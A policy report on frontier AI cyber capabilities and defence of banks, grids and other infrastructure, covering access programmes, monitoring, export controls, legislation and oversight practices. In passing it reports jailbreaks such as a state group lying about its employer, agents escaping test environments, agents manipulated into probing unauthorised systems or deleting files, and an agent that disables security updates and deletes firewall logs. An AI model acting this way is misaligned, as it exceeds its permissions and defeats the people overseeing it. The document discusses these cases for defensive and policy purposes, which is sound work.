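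In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the strongest defensive tools. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for general release at that level, and that it knew of no other developer that had. Ten days later, hundreds of millions of people had access to its Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of a newer model, Mythos 5. Anthropic said Fable's safeguards reduced the model's risks to the level of models already on the market. Even so, defenders probably had a shorter head start than the April announcement led people to expect.

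### Identity checks and OpenAI's programme

Whereas Anthropic chose organisations by how much depended on their software, OpenAI invites defenders to apply, checks who they are and relaxes its models' restrictions in steps as it learns more about them. It argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI launched this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and expanded it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams on 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement.

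At the first tier, people who pass an identity check get ordinary models that refuse fewer security questions. The highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse less. It can also analyse compiled software without the source code, which is valuable to a utility whose supplier has never shared it. OpenAI first offered this model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

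OpenAI's programme is more promising for a small utility, because one engineer can apply without showing that 100 million people depend on the company. The programmes differ less at the highest level of access, where both companies pick a limited group. Their published results do not settle which programme works better, because the companies count different things. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool has contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic reports 10,000 flaws found.

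Identity checks deter people who need to stay anonymous and make false cover stories harder to keep up. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company, and a check on that company might have exposed the lie. Identity checks are much weaker against a criminal who takes over a verified person's account, or a verified tester who tests systems the client hasn't authorised. OpenAI's rules for trusted users forbid stealing data, creating malware and unauthorised testing, but OpenAI has to see what those users do to enforce them.

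### Monitoring and account bans

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can check requests for signs of misuse and close the account responsible. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it admits that it has lost goodwill with customers as a result. A utility has reason to object, since its requests may contain network plans that it doesn't want on anyone else's computers.

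Some business customers arrange for the developer to keep none of their data, which leaves little to investigate. OpenAI says it may therefore limit these customers' access to its more permissive models. It also sees less when a customer uses a model through another company's platform. Operators that most need confidentiality could therefore end up with weaker defensive tools.

Monitoring works best against long campaigns on one developer's service. An attacker who gets administrator-level access in under three hours, as the FBI described, may finish before anyone reviews the alert. A banned customer can also return through one of the illegal resellers the NCSC identified, or switch to a model that nobody monitors.

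### Legal power to delay or restrict a model

A state can restrict access to a model abruptly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

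The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but this kind of misuse is hard to block because defenders make the same request every day.

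Fortune (2026) reported the Commerce Secretary as saying that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with US interests. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. For an operator that had built Fable into its daily work, the order amounted to a nineteen-day outage, and the only protection was to have a second supplier.

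The June executive order is supposed to be voluntary. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that, under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the President could not have imposed licensing without an existing statute or a new one. The export control directive avoided this problem by relying on powers the government already claimed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the order had created preapproval in practice. It noted that OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually on the opposite political side from the foundation, also calls the system de facto licensing.

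Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and says the June directive did not follow such a process.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over the agents that had escaped from test environments. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover those tests because it exempts research. The Commission's powers also don't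 entitle a European bank or utility to use a model that an American company withholds.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict them and fine providers | Powers in force since 2 August |
| US export controls | Let the government bar foreign nationals from using a model | In force; the government applied them to two models in June and has since relaxed them |
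| US executive order of June 2026 | Asks for up to 30 days' assessment before release | In force, but voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Would allow a federal regulator to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Would require approval before an advanced model's release | Bill, not law |
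| SAFE AI Act | Would set binding standards and place government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft, not law |

California's law relies on disclosure and does not require the state's approval for a release. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

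*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department: MONITOR, FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act. MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organisations would test models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test them, even before a developer used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. That liability would matter to an infrastructure company if an AI agent escaped from a test and entered its network. The Act would also let the government require limits on how fast a developer's models gain abilities.

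The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. FRONTIER has lost Republican support since July, when that version had three Republican sponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act's timing is also a problem because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although its emergency halting orders would be available almost at once.

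### Open-weight models and the yearly shutdown

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the only one of these controls that still works is testing before release. A government that bans the model cannot delete existing copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

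Restricting the best closed models therefore delays access to their capabilities only until open models catch up. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. That summer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so a lag of six to seven months would have ended in October or early November.

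That is enough time for a company that patches within days, but often too little for a power station. Suppose defenders use a new closed model on its first day to find a flaw in a plant's control software, and the plant finished its yearly shutdown the day before. Its next chance to patch is about 365 days away. If attackers get an equally capable open-weight model after four months, AISI's lowest figure, the plant is exposed for about 245 days. A six-month delay reduces that to 185 days, and a seven-month delay to 155.

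This example assumes the worst timing. If the shutdown is equally likely to fall on any day of the year after the discovery, the head start is long enough for 49 to 58 percent of such flaws, and the average exposure across all of them is 33 to 47 days. Even an exposed plant may not be attacked, since attackers still have to find the flaw and learn how the site works.

The head start may end much sooner if attackers can find the flaw by studying the patch. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Firefox's source code is public, so its fixes are easy to read. A controller's maker usually ships compiled software, which is harder to study, though OpenAI advertises GPT-5.4-Cyber's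 ability to analyze it. In the worst case, an attacker could work out the flaw on the day the maker issues the patch, and the plant would be exposed for nearly the whole year.

### Restricting capability or spending on resilience

These figures are central to a dispute about where governments and companies should put their effort. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos. That same week, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster attacks.

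In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and conclude that society needs defences that still work when an attacker has one. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central. They criticise those who treat slower AI progress as the main way to stay safe, but accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. For infrastructure, resilience includes separate networks, trained staff, tested backups and the ability to operate by hand.

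The autumn's attacks support them. Intruders mostly used cheap models and old weaknesses, so the NCSC judges that tighter control of Mythos would have prevented few of the break-ins and better basic security nearly all of them.

Those who favour restriction can reply that the most dangerous flaws are the ones nobody has found yet. Network separation limits what an intruder can do with such a flaw, but defenders still need to find and fix it before attackers find it. Glasswing's partners found 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have searched the same code on the same day. Resilience is also slow to build, and small utilities have little money or staff for it. Hashim and colleagues welcome the SAFE AI Act partly because it would let the government limit the pace of progress itself, which would give defenders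 more time with each new model. But defenders would gain that time only if developers beyond the reach of US law slowed down too.

Restricting access to models and building resilience are compatible policies, and Glasswing does both by restricting a model to get software repaired. But they compete for money and political attention, and for most infrastructure operators resilience deserves more of both. A large bank that can patch in a week gains a great deal from a six-month head start. A plant that can patch only during a yearly shutdown gets full protection for roughly half of its flaws. A small water company with nobody to install patches gains almost nothing, and a grant to hire an engineer would help it more than another month's delay in releasing a model.

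## Protecting banks, markets and payment systems

Large banks can patch their software faster than power stations can, but they depend on one another more closely. A bank makes many of its payments with money it expects to receive the same day, so a fault at one firm can leave others short of cash within hours, even if nobody has stolen anything. Financial authorities therefore plan both to keep attackers out and to keep the system running after one gets in.

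### How one firm's incident becomes a crisis

In a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues describe three ways a cyber incident at one institution can threaten the rest. People lose confidence in the institution, nobody else can provide its service, or the disruption spreads through its technical and financial links.

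These channels can reinforce one another. Suppose a bank sends and receives £10 billion on an ordinary day. At 9 a.m. an attack stops it from sending payments, but other banks' systems keep paying it. By midday it holds perhaps £4 billion that those banks expected to get back. They are solvent but have less cash than they planned for, so they delay their own payments, borrow, or sell assets. If several of them sell the same bonds, the price falls, and other firms holding those bonds lose money even if they never dealt with the first bank. The first bank's large depositors can't tell whether it is only offline or has lost their records, so they have good reason to withdraw their money as soon as the service returns.

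A central bank can interrupt this sequence by lending to the banks that are short of cash. The loans give the banks time, but they don't repair corrupted records. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a paper for the IMF by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), recommends that central banks include cyber incidents in their plans for emergency lending.

Parts of this have already happened. In November 2023, ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) hit the US arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. ICBC could not clear trades, which temporarily disrupted the market for US government debt. Adrian and colleagues also point to technical failures, with no attacker involved, in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025. None of these incidents became a financial crisis, and Barbosa and colleagues found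 in 2024 that no cyber incident had yet been systemic.

Banks share operating systems, cloud services, open-source code and payment networks. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) argues that advanced AI models make attackers more likely to find and exploit the same weakness at many institutions at once. Such an attack would undermine the usual remedies, because a bank can't borrow from a rival or send its customers there if the rival is offline too.

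In May the IMF saw two protections that it expected to erode quickly: few people had access to the strongest hacking models, and attackers found closed, specialised financial software harder to target than open-source code. Open-weight models have since weakened the first. The second has a drawback, because the small vendors that write specialised software can be slow to patch it. Adrian and colleagues are particularly worried about poorer countries, whose banks rely more on such vendors and have fewer people to install the patches.

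### What the IMF's loss figures measure

The IMF argued in May that extreme losses could cause funding strains, raise doubts about solvency and disrupt wider markets. It did not estimate the size or likelihood of those losses, so the available figures are those in its 2024 chapter.

Barbosa and colleagues used Advisen, a commercial database of incidents compiled from news reports, regulators and breach notifications. It covered more than 170,000 events at about 90,000 companies in all industries. Most reported direct losses were small, around $0.5 million, but the chapter put extreme losses at $2.5 billion or more. The IMF's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024) reported that the size of these extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017. One extreme incident at a bank could therefore cost as much as all the direct losses that financial firms reported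 between 2020 and early 2024, which also came to about $2.5 billion.

These figures are probably underestimates. Firms report late or not at all, and direct losses leave out damaged reputations, lost future business and most of the harm to people outside the firm. If a payment system goes down for a day, its operator may lose a few million pounds while its users lose far more. The data end in February 2024, before criminals had AI agents that could run an attack, so nobody can use them to estimate the probability of an AI-caused crisis.

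Adrian and colleagues cite a more recent finding from CrowdStrike that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the same network, 65 percent less than a year earlier. CrowdStrike sees only the intrusions it detects, so the average may not hold for every bank. But if it is roughly right, a bank that needs an hour to find someone with the authority to isolate a system will often be too late. This is a strong argument for dividing networks in advance.

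### A checklist for firms

On 15 May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They judged that current models already exceeded what a skilled cyber security practitioner could do, and worked faster and more cheaply. They also listed five areas where firms should be taking steps. The last column of the table below gives a simple suggested test that a bank can run on itself in each area.

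| Area | What the authorities ask of firms | A test a bank could run |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Boards understand the risk and invest accordingly, including in replacing systems that vendors no longer support | Ask directors which unsupported system would do the most damage if it failed |
| Vulnerabilities | Find, rank and fix flaws faster and in larger numbers | Time the last urgent patch, from the supplier's notice to installation |
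| Third parties | Know and manage outside software and services, including open-source code | Name one open-source component and see how long staff take to find every system that uses it |
| Protection | Restrict access, secure networks and data, and consider automated defences | Give a tester one employee's account and see how much the tester can reach |
| Response and recovery | Respond to disruption and recover from it quickly | Rebuild a payment service from backups and time it |

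The authorities say that the statement introduces no new expectations, but it rests on operational resilience rules that already bind British firms. Under those rules, a bank must identify its important services and set the longest disruption to each that it could tolerate. If a bank sets a limit of 24 hours for customer payments, but a rehearsal shows that rebuilding the service from clean backups takes 30, it has a problem under the existing rules, however good its patching is.

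A single bank's rehearsal can't show what happens when five banks are down together. Adrian and colleagues want supervisors to run exercises that combine a technical failure with its financial effects, such as halted settlement, funding stress and forced sales. The people restoring the computers would then have to tell the people arranging emergency loans how long the outage will last. That is often the information responders most need, and it is often unavailable.

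### A thousand flaws and forty fixes a week

The second row of the checklist is hard to carry out. The authorities want firms to fix flaws faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", because a patch can itself break a service. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted banks and airlines.

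If an AI tool finds 1,000 flaws in a bank's systems and the bank can fix 40 a week, fixing them all will take 25 weeks. If 1 percent of patches cause an outage, the bank should expect 10 outages in that time, or one every two and a half weeks.

Suppose 50 of the flaws are dangerous because attackers can reach them from the internet and they affect an important service. If the bank fixes the flaws in no particular order, a dangerous one stays open for 13 weeks on average, counting each as open until the end of the week in which the bank fixes it. Triage means ranking the flaws and fixing the dangerous ones first. The table compares triage with doubling the pace, assuming that the faster pace leaves less time for testing and triples the failure rate.

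| Approach | Weeks to finish | Expected outages | Average wait for a dangerous flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 a week, in no particular order | 25 | 10 | 13 weeks |
| 80 a week, with 3% of patches failing | 12.5 | 30 | About 7 weeks |
| 40 a week, dangerous flaws first | 25 | 10 | 1.2 weeks |
| Dangerous flaws first, and 300 minor ones left to upgrades already planned | 17.5 | 7 | 1.2 weeks |

Rushing causes three times as many outages as triage and still leaves the dangerous flaws open almost six times as long. Triage alone doesn't reduce the total work or the number of outages. The bank saves work only when it decides that some flaws can wait, or removes software that nobody uses.

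Staff can rank flaws wrongly. A dangerous flaw mistaken for a minor one would wait about 14 weeks under the third approach, and longer if left for a planned upgrade. Attackers can also combine several minor flaws into a serious one, and AI agents may make this easier. A bank should update the ranking as new evidence arrives, particularly when attackers start using a flaw elsewhere.

New discoveries matter even more. If the tool finds 30 new flaws a week, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a week, and clearing it takes 100 weeks instead of 25. At 40 new flaws a week, the bank never finishes. It then can't rely on fixing every flaw and has to make sure that an intruder who uses one of the remaining flaws can't get far.

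Patches to payment systems deserve extra testing. If 100 patches affect payments and each has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is about 63 percent. Testing that halves the failure rate lowers that chance to 39 percent. Installing each patch on a few machines first also helps, because a bad patch affects a branch or a back office before it can affect the whole bank.

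The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, also warns that a new version of an AI model may perform worse than the old one and that going back can be difficult or even impossible. The warning appears in the consultation draft of its guidance for financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A bank that uses a model to rank flaws in its systems should therefore check a new version against past decisions before relying on it.

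### The FSB's twelve practices

The FSB's guidance deals mostly with the AI that firms choose to use. The FSB published the draft on 10 June 2026 and the final report on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the practices in the final report, four for the organisation as a whole and eight for individual uses of AI. The table applies them to a hypothetical bank that wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers.

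| Practice | What it could mean for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether agents may make payments at all |
| 2. Governance and accountability | A named manager answers for what the agent pays |
| 3. AI risk management | The bank enters the agent and its risks in a central register |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | The bank updates its rules and staff training as agents improve |
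| 5. Risk assessment | Staff assess the agent before launch and whenever its powers change |
| 6. Technology selection | The bank checks whether a simple rule-based program would do |
| 7. Data governance | Staff keep supplier account details accurate and protect them from tampering |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | The agent's log links every payment to an invoice and an order |
| 9. Performance management | The bank tests the agent on old invoices and tracks its errors |
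| 10. Human oversight | A person approves large payments and payments to new accounts |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Testers try to trick the agent with forged invoices |
| 12. Third-party risk management | The bank can still pay its suppliers if the model's provider fails |

The practices are voluntary, and the FSB has no power to impose them. It expects more from large, closely connected firms and from critical uses. A small insurer that uses AI to summarise documents could reasonably skip several practices that a clearing house would need if it let an AI agent change its settlement instructions.

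The number of practices stayed at twelve after the consultation, but DIGIT reports that the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The final report also includes a case from a large life insurer, where testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The case gives a practical reason to set bounds on how agents are deployed.

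The FSB also wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Such triggers are more useful than a general call for human oversight because an auditor can check whether they worked.

The draft had a significant gap, which the law firm Orrick (2026) pointed out in June: the FSB had not designed its draft practices to address the risks of frontier models, although some would help. A bank could govern its own AI perfectly and still be successfully attacked by a criminal with a better model. The British checklist is the better guide to that threat, but a bank needs both the checklist and the FSB's practices.

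Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and Governor of the Bank of England, warned of the risks from frontier models on 31 August in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). According to the FSB (2026), he considered cyber risk the most immediate concern and called on governments to support safe release and deployment as a priority. He also called for financial firms to have strong response and recovery, and for the technology companies they all rely on to be resilient.

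In the same letter, Bailey worried about investors borrowing more to buy shares and bonds at high prices. A payment outage would make that borrowing more dangerous, because investors who have borrowed heavily may have to sell within hours when prices fall, and the outage could stop them from moving the cash that would prevent the sale.

### What the industry replied

Financial firms mostly liked the FSB's draft. GFMA (2026), a global financial markets trade association, broadly agreed with the draft's account of AI's benefits and risks and welcomed the point that not adopting AI can also be risky. It asked the FSB not to let the practices or case studies become prescriptive rules. GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals* reports similar support for a non-prescriptive approach from the American Bankers Association and the Institute of International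 Finance.

Flexible guidance suits firms, but they also have a good argument for it. A rule that required a person to approve every AI decision would make fraud detection useless, since a bank has to decide on a card payment in about a second. But flexible guidance also lets a firm say it follows all twelve practices without showing that any of them works. Supervisors could ask for results instead, such as the longest time an agent has taken to stop after someone pressed the stop button.

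The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry group, agreed in its *Response to Consultation* that AI strengthens real-time defence, but it asked the FSB to give more attention to how AI shortens the time firms have to fix their weaknesses.

Assurances that British banks were prepared for frontier AI need the same scrutiny. The banks still lacked access to Claude Mythos Preview in mid-July, but that doesn't prove they were unprepared, since they had worked under the resilience rules for years. Timed recoveries and test results would be evidence of preparation, and a bank's general confidence is a poor substitute for them.

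### Models that trade alike

AI can also disrupt markets without an attacker. The FSB lists "market correlations" as one of four main AI-related vulnerabilities, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyber risk, and poor models or data. The worry is that many firms will use similar models trained on similar data, and so make the same trades at the same time.

Suppose 100 funds each hold £50 million of the same bond, and bad news arrives. If the funds use different models, perhaps 10 sell that morning, and buyers have to absorb £500 million. If 60 rely on the same model and it recommends selling, buyers have to absorb £3 billion. In a market that normally absorbs £1 billion in a morning, the price would fall sharply, and the fall could lead the remaining funds to sell as well.

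Each fund could pass its own tests, because selling £50 million does no harm if nobody else is selling. Only an authority that can observe many firms would notice the overlap. Supervisors could ask funds which models and data they use, then test how those models respond to the same news.

So far this is mostly a forecast. The FSB's draft reports little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously, although firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) forecasts benefits from AI, including better risk management and easier buying and selling, but warns that faster trading could make prices more volatile when markets are under stress.

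Exchanges already have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move. A pause gives people time to work out whether the news justifies a fall, but it doesn't create new buyers, and some traders may hurry to sell before trading stops.

### Agents that can move money

Banks already use AI that acts on payments, and one of the FSB's case studies shows a cautious way to do it. A large international bank runs an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and writes rules to catch them. The important safety feature is that the agent can only propose rules, and the bank's fraud team approves every one before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20 percent in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, though the bank credits the agent with only part of that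 improvement.

An agent that makes payments itself needs tighter limits, and a cap on each payment is not enough. With a cap of £10,000, an agent that sends one payment a second can move £36 million in an hour. The bank also needs to cap the daily total and the number of payments, and to delay the first payment to a new account. It should enforce these limits in the payment system, where the agent cannot change them.

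Human approval works only if the person has time to think. If an agent sends an employee 400 requests a day and each takes a minute to check, checking them all takes almost seven hours, and the employee will probably start approving them by habit. Raising the threshold so that only 20 unusual payments need approval may be safer than asking a person to check everything.

Every agent also needs a shut-off. In August 2012 faulty trading software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders over about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. No AI was involved, but the case shows how much a firm can lose when it is slow to stop an automated system. The surest way to stop a payment agent is to cancel its credentials, because that works even if the agent fails to respond to a stop command.

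Stopping a trading agent is more complicated, because it may leave the firm holding positions that nobody is managing. The firm should decide in advance who will take over those positions and how to reduce them. If many firms shut off their agents in the same minute, buyers may disappear just when they are needed. Supervisors should therefore include mass shut-offs in their exercises.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and from schemes such as AI Live Testing. Such examples can help smaller firms, which may not have the staff to design all these controls from scratch.

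### Supervising the suppliers

A bank can set limits on its own agents, but it has little influence over a cloud company that serves half the industry. Regulators use the term "critical third party" for an outside supplier that many institutions depend on. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes the FSB's work on how authorities can monitor firms' reliance on a small number of AI suppliers. Adrian and colleagues found in June 2026 that this monitoring was still at an early stage, with few standard measures and uneven coverage between countries.

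The European Union has the more developed system. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use those registers to identify critical suppliers, and one of the three leads oversight of each supplier. That authority can demand information from the supplier, inspect it, make recommendations, and fine it for refusing to cooperate with an investigation. A supplier may decline to follow a recommendation, but it has to explain why. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of the supplier's services.

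That last power is hard to use. If hundreds of banks run their payments on one cloud service, ordering them to leave it could cause the disruption the law aims to prevent. The overseer's influence comes mainly from inspections, publicity and the supplier's wish to keep its customers.

In Britain, the Treasury designates which suppliers to the financial sector are critical. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then set resilience requirements for the services those suppliers provide to the sector, and require testing and information. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, so they did not yet apply to any.

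Neither system is well suited to AI developers. The EU's first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including the big cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. A bank often reaches a developer's model through a cloud company, so its register may show the cloud contract but little about the model. The registers would then not show that several banks share a model. Adrian and colleagues want authorities to pay more attention to AI that comes "embedded" in other services, and to how easily a firm could replace it.

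Firms can test whether they have a working substitute for an AI model. A bank, for example, could switch its fraud detection to a second model for one ordinary day and compare the results. If the second model misses too many frauds or blocks too many honest customers, the bank does not have a working substitute, even if it has a contract for one.

Neither DORA nor the British regime could have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June, when the US export control directive led Anthropic to switch it off for nineteen days. European and British authorities can require a supplier to prepare for failures, but they cannot overrule a foreign government. A bank therefore has to be able to keep payments and other services that people need every day running without the model, using older software or its own staff. It should find out in advance how many payments an hour it can handle that way.

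## Protecting power grids and other industrial control systems

A grid operator can rarely hold a suspicious command while someone checks it, as a bank can with a payment, because electricity supply has to match demand from second to second and a wrong command to a circuit breaker takes effect at once. Utilities and other industrial operators therefore have to decide in advance how much an AI system may do, depending on where it is in the control system.

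### Where AI sits in a control system

Engineers usually describe an industrial control system in layers, from the equipment at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), co-written by nine agencies from seven countries, uses a common version of this scheme, the Purdue model, to show where AI is or could be used.

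| Level | What is there | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, and the motors and switches that move equipment | None directly, but the sensors supply data for AI models |
| 1: Local controllers | Small computers that each run one process | Small, ready-trained models that detect odd readings or balance load |
| 2: Local supervision | Screens and software for watching one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
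| 3: Site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a site or region and store its measurements | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents for planning, paperwork and security analysis |

The lower levels mostly use older, narrower machine learning to predict a number or flag an unusual reading. Language models and agents are mostly used in the offices, sometimes on data copied out of the plant.

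Grid operators already use machine learning for forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes models that improve forecasts and give control-room staff recommendations in real time. AI forecasts could also fail without an attacker. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, puts peak demand in Texas at 57 gigawatts in a typical winter and 67 in an extreme one. Demand reached 69 gigawatts in the storm of February 2021. A model trained only on earlier winters would have had no example of such a day, which is when operators most need a good forecast.

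Language models are getting closer to the equipment as operators use them for advice. Kroposki points out that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms, and an assistant that sorted 200 alarms into three likely causes would save staff time. The assistant would not control the equipment directly, but it would influence it whenever staff followed its advice.

### What the allied agencies advise

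The nine agencies set out four principles for operators in December 2025. The first is to understand how AI fails and train staff accordingly. The second is to consider whether the plant needs AI at all, and to protect the data it uses. The third is to assign responsibilities and test AI away from live equipment. The fourth is to build in human oversight and a safe way for the AI to fail.

The principles are voluntary. BP, some Australian operators and five companies that sell network or security products contributed to them, and recommendations such as continuous monitoring could bring the five companies business. But the agencies also discourage unnecessary AI purchases by telling operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job.

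Their firmest advice is that operators almost certainly should not use language models, which can invent plausible but false answers, to make safety decisions in an industrial plant. "Safety" here means physical safety, such as keeping a boiler's pressure below its bursting point.

In May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes countries published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. In one of their examples, an agent with the goal of maximising uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. In another, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. The agencies wrote mainly about office IT and refer industrial operators to the December principles.

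At a power company, even an agent that books repair crews may not be low-risk. If it can read the crew schedule, the list of planned outages and the suppliers' emails, it can work out where the grid will be weakest on a given day. An operator should therefore classify an agent by the worst thing its permissions would allow, not by its assigned task. In August, after an incident involving an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice about low-risk tasks. It added that an agent's ability to exploit software flaws can make unsafe actions more likely.

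### Whether to use AI, and what it may read

The December principles include a fictional example of how to decide whether to use AI. A company is considering an AI system that would predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and wants it to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. These targets let the company compare the system with a cheaper option, such as a vibration sensor with a fixed alarm level.

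The company in the example also requires false alarms to be rare, which is difficult because failures are rare too. Suppose 10 of a utility's 1,000 pumps will fail in the next month. A model that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy pumps produces about 59 warnings, only nine of them real. Crews will find nothing wrong at about six of every seven sites, so they will soon stop treating the warnings as urgent.

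If a plant decides to use AI, CISA and its partners recommend that the plant push data out to it, so that the AI has no standing connection into the control network. Hardware that passes data in only one direction can enforce this. An intruder who takes over the AI then can't use it to reach the control network. But this doesn't protect against bad advice, because an engineer who reads a wrong recommendation in the office can still act on it in the control room.

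Network diagrams, equipment lists and descriptions of safety systems need special protection because they stay useful to an attacker for years. A single voltage reading goes out of date quickly, but a model trained on many such readings may retain their patterns for much longer.

An operator may also acquire AI without choosing to, since some industrial devices now have it built in and may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to write contracts that require the vendor to disclose what AI the product contains and where the models run, report any sign that the AI gives improper advice, and let the operator switch the AI features off.

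### What it may change, and who approves

Thapa and colleagues argue that bounded deployment should be the default for industrial actions that are high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible. They suggest using read-only modes, expanding authority in stages, and separating advice from the operation of equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise recommends starting agents on lower-risk uses before widening their autonomy. The table shows one way to apply this to an AI system that helps control voltage at a substation.

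| Stage | What the AI does | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Records the settings it would have chosen | Simpler tools have not done the job |
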